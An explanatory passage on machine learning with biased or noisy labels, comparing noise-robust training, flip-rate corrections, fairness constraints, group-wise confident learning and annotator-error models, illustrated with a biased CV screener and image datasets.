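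A second comparison used a different network and methods that also learn from images without labels. At 20% noise, plain training scored 68.50% and DivideMix scored 70.27%. Much of that difference comes from MixUp, a part of DivideMix that trains on blends of pairs of images. MixUp alone scored 69.37%, so DivideMix's selection and relabelling added less than a percentage point. A check of the images DivideMix kept showed that it had filtered the errors well in only three of the 20 classes.

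The 68.50% is close to the expected accuracy of a network that copies the labels. The same network scored 85.17% after training on clean labels. If it got every example in one of every five subclasses wrong and did equally well on the rest, it would score 0.8 × 85.17%, or 68.1%.

At 12% noise, the results were better than case 3 would suggest. A network that copied the most common label in each subclass would again score about 68%, but plain training reached 74.27%, MixUp 75.83% and DivideMix 79.06%. Removal seems to have helped even though 60% of the labels in the affected subclasses were wrong. This is probably because whales vary, and some resemble seals and dolphins, whose labels are correct. The applicants in case 3 all have the same CV, so similar inputs with correct labels can't help in that case.

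Early stopping worked in every class as long as most labels in the affected subclass were correct. Once more than half were wrong, the number of wrong labels the network fitted rose rapidly. Errors were easiest to detect in uniform classes such as trees and flowers, where a wrongly labeled image stands out. They were harder to detect in varied classes such as insects, and when the affected subclass resembled the class it was moved to, as whales resemble fish.

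### Leather jackets

Bai and colleagues also looked for such errors in real datasets. Part of Clothing1M has both clean and observed labels, so they could measure errors within groups of similar photographs. In one group of leather jackets, 313 photographs had wrong labels, mostly "trench coat" judging by the examples they show, and only 23 had correct ones. Early stopping entrenched the errors by removing all 23 correctly labeled jackets, which raised the group's error rate from 93% to nearly 100%.

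Two similar groups were sleep T-shirts labeled as underwear and padded vests labeled as tank tops. In WebVision, a collection of web images, mislabeled images shared visual features such as colour. Many of the mislabeled images in the "electric ray" class, for instance, were black and white.

They found examples of subclass-dominant noise in real datasets by inspecting clusters, but they did not measure how common it is, so the examples don't establish their conclusion that it is pervasive. For WebVision, they also had to use predictions from pretrained networks instead of clean labels. Other errors in Clothing1M were scattered, such as confusions between sweaters and knitwear, which differ more in material than in appearance.

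### Why the usual checks miss the problem

A dataset can have a low overall error rate and still have a high error rate on one kind of input. Someone who checked 1,000 random labels in the aircraft dataset would expect to find about 27 errors and might well approve the data. But about 27% of all aeroplanes, including every landed one, would have the wrong label, and about 21% of the images labeled "car" would be aeroplanes. Checking the error rate for each class would give some warning, and looking at the 27 errors would give more, since they would all be landed aeroplanes labeled "car".

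Overall accuracy can hide the problem even when the test labels are clean. A network that misclassified every landed aircraft and nothing else would still be 97.3% accurate.

Validation on held-out data is worse than uninformative if the same people labeled those data, because it rewards the model that copies their errors:

| Data | Correct rule: agreement with biased labels | Biased rule: agreement with biased labels | Correct rule: true accuracy | Biased rule: true accuracy |
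| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 3 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Case 4 | 49% | 51% | 70% | 30% |
| Landed aircraft | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR20-SDN, 20% wrong | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In cases 3 and 4, the correct rule accepts everyone with the CV and the biased rule rejects them all. For the images, the correct rule makes no errors and the biased rule makes exactly the labellers' errors. A company that used this measure to choose between the two rules, pick a stopping epoch, or tune β would prefer the biased rule every time.

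Validation on noisy labels is common and often works. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends stopping when accuracy on noisy validation labels starts to fall, and reports good results on standard image datasets with typical kinds of noise, including errors that favour one wrong class. As long as the correct label is the most common one for each kind of input, a better classifier usually matches more of the noisy labels. The table shows what happens when the correct label is not the most common one.

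### NoiseCluster

A network that has learned to label whales as fish may still represent them differently from fish. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR20-SDN for 300 epochs, then retrained only its last layer with clean labels. With 20% noise, this raised accuracy from 68.50% to 81.67%, not far below the 85.28% for a network trained on clean labels. After the same amount of random noise, retraining the last layer gave only 73.43%. Concentrated errors harmed the network's predictions more than random errors did, but did less harm to the features learned by its earlier layers.

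NoiseCluster tries to use these features without clean labels:

1. Train the network on all the observed labels, well past the point where early stopping would end. In the main experiments, this took 80 of the 300 epochs.
2. Take the numerical features from the layer before the last, and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
3. For each observed class, divide its images into groups wherever they are densely packed.
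4. Assume that the largest group in the class has correct labels, and treat the other groups as suspect.
5. Measure how far each suspect group is from the nearby images of each class, using an average of the 20 smallest distances.
6. Give the whole group the label of the nearest class, and continue training on the new labels.

Suppose every whale is labeled "fish". The images labeled "fish" should then form a large group of real fish and a smaller group of whales. If the whales are closest to seals and dolphins, the method relabels them all as "aquatic mammals".

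CORES2 assumes that most labels are correct at every input. NoiseCluster instead requires the mislabeled images to form a separate group that is smaller than the group of correctly labeled images and lies near its true class. The size requirement still means that most labels must be correct, but across each observed class as a whole rather than at every input. CIFAR20-SDN meets it by design, because mislabeled images never make up more than a fifth of an observed class.

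Most of the improvement came from finding the groups. Without the relabelling step, NoiseCluster scored 71.42% at 20% noise, compared with 72.67% for the full method and 65.23% for plain training.

The longer training also mattered. NoiseCluster did poorly with features from epoch 20, worked about equally well with features from epochs 50 to 100, and declined only slightly by epoch 200. This goes against the usual view that training should stop before the network fits the noise, but later work gives it some support. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on data in which 20% of the images were cars with random labels. Smaller networks got worse at the main task as they memorised the cars, but large, deep ones did best after memorising all of them. These errors were random and affected only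 the cars, so the experiment supports longer training but not the claim about clusters.

Bai and colleagues say that their method may struggle when correctly and incorrectly labeled examples are too similar. The mislabeled group may then merge with the main group of the class it was wrongly assigned to, as sweaters do with knitwear. This could easily happen with CVs, because a good candidate the screener wrongly rejected may look much like a slightly weaker one the screener rightly rejected.

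The method also does not overcome the limit on what can be inferred from observed labels. NoiseCluster would produce the same result for a CV whether the screener was harsh, the screener was lenient, or the CV was ambiguous. That result depends on which other CVs look similar, and it is correct only if similar CVs deserve the same label.

Clusters can also be misleading when the features are poor. *Enhancing Sample Utilization* (2025) tested this on photographs of cars, with half the labels randomly wrong. New networks trained on labels from clusters of an early-stopped network's features improved at first and then got much worse. The paper attributes the decline mainly to additional errors in the cluster labels, whose accuracy depended on the quality of the features.

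To handle a mixture of scattered and concentrated errors, Bai and colleagues suggest removing the scattered ones with early stopping and then applying NoiseCluster to what remains. Early stopping would also discard the 23 correctly labeled leather jackets, but this does little harm because NoiseCluster gives the whole group one label anyway.

On Clothing1M, NoiseCluster reached 75.51% accuracy, against 69.21% for plain training and 74.81% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Its lead over other methods is much smaller than on CIFAR20-SDN, which the team built to contain exactly the errors that NoiseCluster is designed to find.

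### Pretrained models

Bai and colleagues tested whether better features, learned without labels, protect a network from wrong labels. They pretrained two networks on the images in CIFAR20-SDN, using different self-supervised methods, and then trained them on noisy labels, 18% of which were wrong. Both networks learned the clean examples faster than a network trained from scratch, but they also memorised the wrong labels faster. The network with the better features memorised them fastest. After a few epochs, the gap between clean and corrupted examples, which early stopping relies on, was much smaller than without pretraining.

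*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that self-supervised pretraining on the same noisy dataset consistently improved both accuracy and the detection of wrong labels. The two results may be compatible. Good features place similar images close together, which makes an isolated error stand out but makes an error shared by many similar images easier to learn.

Nobody seems to have repeated the CIFAR20-SDN experiments with large pretrained models, but some recent work tests related errors. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers on fixed DINOv2 features to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion, one of which was about 54 times as common as the rarest. They changed up to 40% of labels, either at random or to a similar diagnosis. With 40% changed at random, Co-teaching reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the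 eight kinds) of 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for plain training. With 40% changed to a similar diagnosis, Co-teaching reached only 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for plain training.

In the second test, Co-teaching correctly identified no examples of three of the eight kinds, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Its ordinary accuracy was still 68%, which would look acceptable on its own. The 61% overlap between the loss distributions of clean and corrupted examples helps explain the failure. Rare classes also contributed, since Co-teaching did not fail in the same way on a more balanced set of blood-cell images.

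Ma and colleagues found a related problem with DISC, another selection method, on skin images. The model fitted wrong labels early in training, which lowered its confidence in the clean ones.

Li and Wang got better results by keeping only examples whose labels match the prediction of a simple classifier. Their method scored 56.7% with similar-diagnosis errors. But Bai and colleagues used almost the same criterion in the aircraft experiment, and there it accepted the wrong labels from the start. The criterion probably works only while most labels on each kind of input are correct.

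A more promising approach is to look for errors after the model has fitted them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the gradient, which is how each of the network's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. They ignore the gradient's size, which shrinks once the network has fitted a label, and compare its pattern with the average pattern for each observed class. They then relabel the example as the closest other class and flag it if the new label fits the pattern better.

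On photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong, the method found 97% of the wrong labels when the errors were random but only 49% when each wrong label was a related species. On CIFAR-100 photographs with human labels, it found 54% of errors between broad groups of classes and 28% of errors within them. So it too misses many of the confusions that people are most likely to make. The experiments did not include a subclass in which most labels were wrong. In such a subclass, the mislabeled images would also shift the average pattern of the class they were assigned to, which might make the errors harder to detect.

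The method was less reliable on text. In nine tests with language models, its score ranked a wrong label above a correct one about 72% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Other scores that use only the final model did so 53% to 58% of the time.

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and these labels can also contain concentrated errors. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models label a dataset of relationships between words, and about half the labels were wrong. The error rate varied a lot between classes. The mistakes followed relationships between the classes and looked similar across three language models, so majority voting among the three would leave many of the errors in place.

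Their remedy sets aside the examples that look most suspicious during training, then looks for their likely true labels among similar texts. It raised the accuracy of a smaller language model by about 7% on average. Like NoiseCluster, it assumes that texts of the same class are close together in the model's features. But it takes candidate labels from neighbouring texts, so it would fail if the labelling model made the same mistake on all of them.

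## Can knowing the form of the bias recover the right classifier?

A company that knows something about how its screener errs can rule out some of the explanations that fit its data. How much it can recover depends on how precise that knowledge is.

### Known flip rates

If the company knows both flip rates for a kind of CV, it can calculate the true class probability with the formula from Menon and colleagues, p = (q − u)/(1 − v − u). In case 4, u is 0 and v is 0.3, so p is 0.49/0.7 = 0.7. In case 3, v is 0.6, so p is 0.40/0.4 = 1. The formula also works when each group has its own flip rates, as Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*

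Alternatively, the company can keep q and change the threshold. The true probability p is above one half exactly when q is above (1 + u − v)/2, which is 0.35 in case 4 and 0.20 in case 3. Each CV's q is above its threshold, so the company accepts both.

Dividing by 1 − v − u magnifies sampling error. With 100 applicants, the observed rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points. The estimate of p is then off by about 7 points when v is 0.3 and 12 points when v is 0.6.

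The decision itself often needs much less precision. If the screener never wrongly accepts anyone, any assumed v above 0.02 gives the right answer in case 4, and any above 0.2 gives it in case 3. But a wrong v can also create errors. If a CV has an observed rate of 0.40 because only 40% of those applicants would do well, assuming v is 0.3 raises the estimate to 0.57, and the company wrongly accepts them all.

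An overestimate of v is sometimes detectable. If v were 0.6 everywhere, no CV could have an observed rate above 0.40, so a CV with a rate of 0.70 would give an impossible probability of 1.75. This check does not detect underestimates.

### Upper bounds on the flip rates

A company is more likely to know a limit, such as "the screener never rejects more than 30% of good candidates of any kind". Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, show that such limits are enough to determine the Bayes-optimal label for some inputs. (This Cheng did not lead CORES2 or the work on majority votes.) They call an example distilled if its label is Bayes-optimal, and use the limits to find such examples in noisy data.

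Let v_max and u_max be the highest possible flip rates. The observed positives at an input include at least the true positives that the labeller left alone, so q is at least (1 − v_max) · p. If "positive" were the better answer, p would be at least one half and q at least (1 − v_max)/2. A lower q therefore proves that "negative" is the better answer. The same argument applied to observed negatives shows that 1 − q is at least (1 − u_max) · (1 − p). This gives two thresholds:

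- If q is below (1 − v_max)/2, the Bayes-optimal label is negative.
- If q is above (1 + u_max)/2, the Bayes-optimal label is positive.

The method gives no answer between the thresholds. The screener's thresholds are 0.35 and 0.50 when v_max is 0.3 and u_max is 0. The method labels the CV in cases 1 and 2 positive and leaves case 4 undecided, as with the single limit in the first section. Sample removal would have dropped the 49 correct positive labels in case 4.

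These limits alone cannot give sharper thresholds. An observed rate of 0.49 could come from a true rate of 0.70 with 30% of positives flipped, or from a true rate of 0.49 with no errors.

If the true flip rate exceeds the assumed limit, the method can assign wrong labels instead of abstaining. A company that set v_max at 0.1 would have a lower threshold of 0.45 and would label everyone in case 3 negative, although all of them are good. Setting the limit too high is safer, because the method then only abstains more often. The method also relies on good estimates of q. A network that has memorised its training labels gives probabilities near 0 or 1, which pass almost any threshold.

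A classifier trained only on distilled examples sees no inputs between the thresholds, so it is not guaranteed to approach the Bayes-optimal classifier as data accumulate. Cheng and colleagues therefore have people label a small random sample of these inputs, and then give more weight to kinds of input that are rarer among the distilled examples than in the original data.

Their guarantee assumes that the hand-made labels are Bayes-optimal, which is stronger than assuming they are clean. In case 4, a perfect investigator who found out how an applicant performed would correctly answer "negative" 30% of the time. To get Bayes-optimal labels, the company would need several answers per CV or a model that averages over similar CVs.

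### Learning how the labeller treats clear cases

Yang and colleagues use distilled examples to learn about the inputs on which the thresholds give no answer. Their method estimates a Bayes-label transition matrix for each input. This is a table of the probabilities of each observed label, with one row for each possible Bayes-optimal label. The training has three stages:

1. Estimate the observed class probabilities and collect the distilled examples.
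2. Train a network to produce the table for any input, using the inferred Bayes-optimal labels and the observed labels of the distilled examples.
3. Fix that network and train a classifier on all the data. Combine the classifier's prediction with the table to predict the observed label, and adjust the classifier until these predictions fit.

A table for clean labels would separate bias from ambiguity, but there is no comparable training data for it, because we can't tell from the thresholds which individual labels are wrong. Bayes-optimal labels are also simpler to model, since each input has exactly one.

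The drawback is that the table mixes ambiguity with bias. In case 4, the row for "positive" has a 51% chance of a negative label, with 30 points from ambiguity and 21 from error. The classifier can therefore learn the better answer but not the true probability of 0.7, which the company would need if its two kinds of mistake had different costs.

Provided the limits hold, every distilled example has a majority label that is already correct. The network therefore gets no correctly labelled inputs from the disagreement region, and it relies on the labeller treating unclear cases like clear ones. Suppose the distilled examples from group B are excellent candidates, whom the screener accepts 70% of the time, and hopeless ones, whom the screener never accepts. If the same rates apply to the CV in case 4, the classifier best fits an observed acceptance rate of 0.49 by giving "positive" a probability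 of 0.49/0.70 = 0.70, so it correctly accepts the applicants. But a screener might treat excellent candidates fairly and discriminate only among borderline ones, which seems quite plausible in hiring. The rates for the distilled examples would then show no bias, and the classifier would reject everyone in case 4.

The method does no better when the assumed limit on the flip rate doesn't hold. If every whale in a dataset is labeled "fish", that label passes any threshold, so the method treats it as Bayes-optimal. This may be why the method did slightly worse than plain training when Bai and colleagues tested it with 20% of labels wrong.

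### Comparing two groups

Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups are alike in certain ways, so that differences in the labels reveal the bias. They therefore don't need to know the flip rates or any limits on them.

In their model, group B makes up a share b of the population. Each group has its own Bayes-optimal classifier, because the same CV may mean different things in different groups. If one classifier suited both, the company could simply train on group A, whose labels are all correct. Three further assumptions do most of the work:

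- The two Bayes-optimal classifiers accept the same share of their groups.
- In both groups, the true label differs from the Bayes-optimal one with the same probability η for every applicant.
- The screener flips group B's positive labels at the same rate v, whatever the CV.

Together, the first two imply equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group would truly do well.

With η at 1/3, two-thirds of the applicants whom the best rule accepts would do well. The screener leaves a share 1 − v of their positive labels unchanged, so positives remain the majority only if (2/3) · (1 − v) is above one half. Flipping just over a quarter of positives is enough to reverse the majority, and plain training then rejects all of group B. In general, the tipping point is

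v = (1 − 2η) / (2 · (1 − η)).

The tipping point for v falls from 50% when labels are certain to 29% when η is 0.3. In Case 4, η and v are both 0.3, so v is just past that point.

Their remedy is to train under a constraint called Equal Opportunity, which requires the rule to accept the same share of positive applicants (the true-positive rate) in both groups. The company has only the biased labels, so it measures this rate among applicants whose observed label is positive.

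Suppose there are 600 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group is on the favourable side of its best rule, η is 0.3 and v is 0.3. The favourable half of group B is then case 4, with 49 positive and 51 negative labels, and the other half has 21 positive and 79 negative. The table shows how often four rules disagree with the observed labels.

| Rule | Disagreements, group A | Disagreements, group B | Total | True-positive rates, A and B |
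| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule for both groups | 180 | 72 | 252 | 70% and 70% |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 180 | 70 | 250 | 70% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 300 | 70 | 370 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 300 | 130 | 430 | 100% and 100% |

Plain training chooses the rule that rejects all of group B, since it has the fewest disagreements with the biased labels. On the clean labels, that rule makes 280 errors and the best rule makes 240. Equal Opportunity excludes the rule plain training chose, because a company that rejects all of group B must also reject all of group A, which adds 120 disagreements. The best rule satisfies the constraint because the screener's flips are spread evenly over group B's good candidates. The flips reduce the number of positive labels but not the share of them on the favourable side, which is still 49 out of 70.

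Among all rules that satisfy the constraint, the best rule also has the fewest disagreements with the biased labels. Blum and Stangl prove that it's enough to compare the best rule with rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. Any other permitted rule can be improved until it is a mixture of the best rule and one of those two, and the number of disagreements changes linearly with the mixing proportion.

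### The exact conditions

The full model also allows for missing applicants. A share k₊ of group B's good candidates and a share k₋ of its weak ones appear in the data, before the screener flips any labels. With unlimited data, Equal Opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − b)(1 − 2η) + b · [(1 − η) · k₊ · (1 − 2v) − η · k₋] > 0

and

(1 − b)(1 − 2η) + b · [(1 − η) · k₋ − η · k₊ · (1 − 2v)] > 0.

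The first inequality means that the best rule beats rejecting everyone, and the second that it beats accepting everyone. When nobody is missing, the second always holds and the first simplifies to

b · v < (1 − 2η) / (2 · (1 − η)).

The right-hand side is the flip rate above which plain training fails, so the constraint in effect multiplies the flip rate by b, group B's share of the population. With η at 1/3, plain training fails once v exceeds 1/4, while constrained training fails once b · v exceeds 1/4. If group B is no more than a quarter of the population, the constraint works for any v below 1. If group B is half the population, the constraint works only for v below 1/2.

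Past that limit, the constraint does harm. The permitted rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels rejects everybody, whereas training without the constraint would at least have classified group A correctly.

### Other fairness constraints and reweighting

Equalized Odds also requires the groups to have equal false-positive rates, meaning the share of applicants with negative labels whom the rule accepts. In the example, the best rule accepts 90 of the 300 applicants with negative labels in group A, or 30%, but 51 of the 130 in group B, or 39%. The extra acceptances in group B are mostly good candidates whom the screener rejected. Equalized Odds counts these acceptances as false positives and so excludes the best rule.

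Demographic Parity requires the company to accept the same share of each group, which fails when applicants are missing from the data. If labels are certain, half of each group is good, and half of group B's good candidates are missing, then the best rule accepts half of group A but only a third of the visible members of group B.

Blum and Stangl seem to be wrong when they write that Demographic Parity has similar limitations if the only problem is flipped labels. Flipping a label doesn't change who is in the data, so the best rule in the example still accepts half of each group. It also has the fewest disagreements of any rule that accepts equal shares. Sharma and Deshpande later proved exact conditions for Demographic Parity, and when nobody is missing from the data, these reduce to the same limit on b · v as for Equal Opportunity.

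Another option is to give group B's positive labels more weight, until they make up the same weighted share as in group A. In the example, half of group A's labels are positive but only 70 of group B's 200 are, so each positive in group B needs a weight of 130/70, or about 1.86. On the favourable side, the 49 positives then count as 91, more than the 51 negatives. On the other side, the 21 positives count as 39, still fewer than the 79 negatives. For label flips alone, this works at any v below 1, however large group B is.

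Reweighting can fail when labels are wrong and applicants are also missing, because the two distortions may cancel out in the share of positive labels. Suppose a quarter of group B's applicants are good, the screener rejects half of those, and two-thirds of the weak applicants are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are positive, just as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing.

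### If the base rates differ

Reweighting replaces a known flip rate with the assumption that both groups have the same base rate. If half of group A does well and group B is equally good, an observed positive rate of 35% in group B implies that the screener flips 30% of that group's positives to negatives.

Suppose the screener's flip rate in the example were 0.6. The favourable half of group B would have 28 positive and 72 negative labels, and the other half would have 12 and 88. Equal Opportunity would still correctly accept the favourable half. But the data would look the same if the screener made no mistakes and applicants had a 28% chance of doing well in the favourable half and a 12% chance in the other. Equal Opportunity would then accept the favourable half too, and 72 of those 100 decisions would be wrong, compared with 28 if the company rejected that half.

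The constraint can reduce accuracy even when applicants' chances of success are equally easy to recognise in both groups. Suppose all labels are correct and η is 0.3, but only 40 of the 200 applicants in group B are on the favourable side. The best rule then has a true-positive rate of 37% in group B and 70% in group A, so it violates the constraint. The way to comply with the fewest errors is to accept 84 more applicants from group B, each with only a 30% chance of success, which raises the number of errors from 240 to about 274.

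Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but defend the assumption for others, such as alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. In medicine the assumption is often false, because some diseases are more common in some groups. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. It notes that the Bayes-optimal classifier may violate fairness constraints, and calculates how much accuracy a company must then give up to satisfy them.

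The constraint also depends on the screener flipping labels evenly. If the screener in the original example flipped positives only on the favourable side, the best rule's measured true-positive rate in group B would be 49 out of 79, or 62%. To reach 70%, the company would also accept 21 weak applicants.

### How far the result extends

In Blum and Stangl's model, every applicant has a true probability of either η or 1 − η. Real applicants' probabilities cover the whole range, so Sharma and Deshpande ask what happens when they relax this assumption.

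They first show that the model's biases never change the order of applicants within a group. The best rule under Equal Opportunity therefore accepts everyone in a group whose true probability is above that group's threshold. This rule matches the Bayes-optimal classifier whenever no applicant's true probability lies between their group's threshold and one half. With η at 0.3, nobody is between 0.3 and 0.7, so any threshold in that gap gives the Bayes-optimal classifier. The inequalities above are exactly the conditions that keep both groups' thresholds in the gap.

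The result therefore still holds if the applicants' uncertainty varies, as long as it never exceeds η and base rates remain equal. The inequalities are then sufficient but may no longer be necessary.

When applicants do fall inside the gap, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that may abstain. With a suitable penalty for abstaining, the best such classifier decides only on applicants with a true probability of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Under the same inequalities, Equal Opportunity training on the biased data recovers all of those decisions. As with the distilled examples, people must decide on the applicants in between. Unlike distillation, this method doesn't require the company to know the flip rate, but the abstaining classifier must have equal true-positive rates on the clean data.

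The results also cover restricted families of classifiers, such as straight-line rules. Here the best classifier in the family must be robust, which roughly means that it remains the best after any order-preserving change of at most ε to the true probabilities. For label flips alone, the condition simplifies to b · v ≤ ε. If group B is 20% of the population (b = 0.2) and ε is 0.05, the constraint can handle a flip rate v of up to 25%. Checking robustness would require clean labels, so a company could not easily confirm that the condition holds.

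Bias can also recur at several stages of a process. If each of five stages wrongly relabels 10% of the remaining positives in group B as negatives, the total flip rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This total rate has to satisfy the inequalities.

All these extensions keep the central assumption that the classifier the company wants to recover is already fair on the clean data. Sharma and Deshpande themselves call the bias models too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

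### Cleaning each group separately

Fairness constraints can produce a better rule, but they don't identify the wrong labels. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) presents DeCoLe, a method meant to find them without assuming equal base rates. DeCoLe applies confident learning to each group with a separate classifier and thresholds.

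This would fix a failure described in the previous section, where adding 1,000 strong applicants from group A stopped confident learning from flagging the 600 wrong rejections in case 3. If the other applicants in that dataset belong to group B, DeCoLe sets group B's positive threshold without using group A, so the threshold stays at 0.40 and DeCoLe flags all 600.

The same problem can occur within a group. Suppose group B also includes 1,000 applicants like those in case 1, all of them good, and the screener rejects only 30% of them. Group B's positive threshold rises to 0.59. DeCoLe then finds the 300 wrong rejections among the new applicants but misses the 600 in case 3. Its guarantee doesn't cover this situation because it assumes that flip rates depend only on the group and the clean label. It also requires every flip rate to be below one half.

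The guarantee also doesn't cover ambiguous cases. It assumes that, apart from limited random errors, the classifier's probabilities depend only on an example's group and clean label, which is impossible if applicants with identical CVs have different clean labels. With 1,000 applicants like those in case 4 and 400 hopeless ones, DeCoLe would flag all 510 negative labels among the case 4 applicants, although 300 of them are correct. Dropping all 510 would happen to produce the right decision, since only positive labels would remain for those applicants. But anyone who used the flags to estimate the screener's error rate would greatly overestimate it.

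Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial examples, 30% of them from a disadvantaged group. The table shows the share of wrong labels each method found, and the share of the remaining labels that were correct, when 40% of that group's positive labels were changed to negative.

| Method | Wrong labels found, disadvantaged group | Wrong labels found, other group | Remaining labels correct, disadvantaged group |
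| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeCoLe | 81.7% | 76.2% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning | 22.0% | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Co-teaching | 22.6% | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| Random removal | 13.9% | 14.3% | 62.6% |

At a 30% flip rate, DeCoLe still found about 70% of the disadvantaged group's wrong labels, while confident learning found between 27% and 34%.

These measures do not directly penalise false alarms, but an earlier paper by the same team, *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023), found in a similar simulation that DeCoLe's flags were also more often correct.

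Much of DeCoLe's advantage probably comes from the design of the data. The two groups had very different relationships between features and clean labels, so their best straight-line rules were almost at right angles. All the methods used logistic regression, and a single line fitted to both groups mostly followed the larger one. DeCoLe also did better when both groups had the same rate of their main type of error, which suggests that separate models help even without unequal error rates. A flexible model that knew each example's group might narrow the gap.

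The team also tested DeCoLe on real posts that people had rated for hate speech. The observed label was the answer to a single question, whether the post was hate speech. The reference label combined ratings on eight aspects, such as whether the post incites violence, and left out ratings from inconsistent raters. The team ran separate tests with posts grouped by the sexuality, race or gender of the people they targeted, and paid particular attention to hateful posts labeled as harmless.

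DeCoLe found the largest share of these errors in all nine groups. It also found the largest share of wrong labels overall in every group except posts about men, where it came second. These results are stronger evidence than the simulation's, because the errors were real and probably depended on more than the group and the clean label. But the reference labels also come from human ratings, so the test can't detect a bias that affects the raters' answers to all the questions.

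## How far do trusted labels go, and would more annotators do as well?

A company that doesn't know what kinds of mistakes its screener makes can pay to have more people label each CV, or to find out the truth about a few applicants. Extra opinions are usually cheaper, but they only help with some kinds of mistakes.

### More votes

Suppose several screeners judge each applicant independently and the company follows the majority. The table shows how often the majority is wrong about a good candidate.

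| Number of votes | Each vote wrong 30% of the time | Each vote wrong 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | about 0.001% | 98% |

Extra votes soon make mistakes negligible at the error rate of case 1, but they make the wrong answer almost certain at the error rate of case 3. Cheng and Duchi's proofs in favour of majority voting don't cover case 3, because they assume that votes are drawn from the true class probabilities.

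Voting also makes the problem harder to notice. One harsh screener still accepts 40% of the case 3 applicants, which might make someone suspicious, but a majority vote of 101 such screeners accepts only 2%.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote treats all annotators alike. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any true answers. Their application was patient records. The method works as follows:

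1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each annotator records each class as each other class.
3. For every item, recalculate the probability of each possible true label. Multiply the overall share of that class by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they gave, then rescale the results to add up to one.
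4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

Suppose half of all applicants are good. Screener A is right about 90% of good applicants and 90% of weak ones. Screeners B and C each reject 40% of good applicants but never accept a weak one. If A accepts an applicant and B and C reject them, the majority vote is to reject. But A is nine times as likely to accept a good applicant as a weak one, and B and C are each 0.4 times as likely to reject a good applicant as a weak one. The odds that the applicant is good are therefore 9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.44 to 1, or a probability of 59%.

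This can help a lot when annotators have different faults. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, majority voting scored 81.2% and the Dawid-Skene method 88.2%. With seven labels, the scores were 91.0% and 97.0%.

The information comes from how often annotators agree. Take two annotators who make errors independently at rates e₁ and e₂, whatever the true label. If a is the share of items on which they agree, then

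2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) · (1 − 2e₂).

Three annotators give three such equations, which are enough to find all three error rates if we assume that annotators are right more often than wrong. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. Without that assumption, they could also be 90%, 80% and 70%, which would produce the same agreement.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, prove that a version of the method recovers the true labels and the error rates if there are enough annotators and items. Their main conditions are:

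- Once the true label is fixed, the annotators' answers are independent of one another.
- Each annotator has the same error rates for every item in a class.
- The annotators form three groups, and within each group the correct label is on average more common than any particular wrong one.

Annotators who were independently wrong 60% of the time on everything would agree on 52% of items, just as they would if they were wrong 40% of the time. The method would estimate a 40% error rate and reverse every label. If they were wrong 60% of the time on only one kind of CV, the second condition would fail, and the method could not represent the difference in error rates.

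The method also assumes that each item has one true class, which makes it a poor fit for ambiguous inputs. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested it on models meant to predict the distribution of human answers. The method made every measure worse on both datasets, however many annotators there were.

### Errors that annotators share

Suppose three screeners judge a pool of 1,000 candidates correctly, except that they all reject the same 100 good ones. Because they agree about every candidate, the Dawid-Skene method estimates that each screener's error rate is zero, when it is actually 10%.

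More complex models have the same weakness. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as an extension of Dawid-Skene, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and the annotator labels the item correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). With two classes, flipping both an item's true label and the sign of its β doesn't change the probability of any vote. An item that good annotators mostly get wrong is therefore indistinguishable from an easy item with the opposite label.

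In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this for judges who give numerical scores. Each score is the true quality of a response plus that judge's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share.

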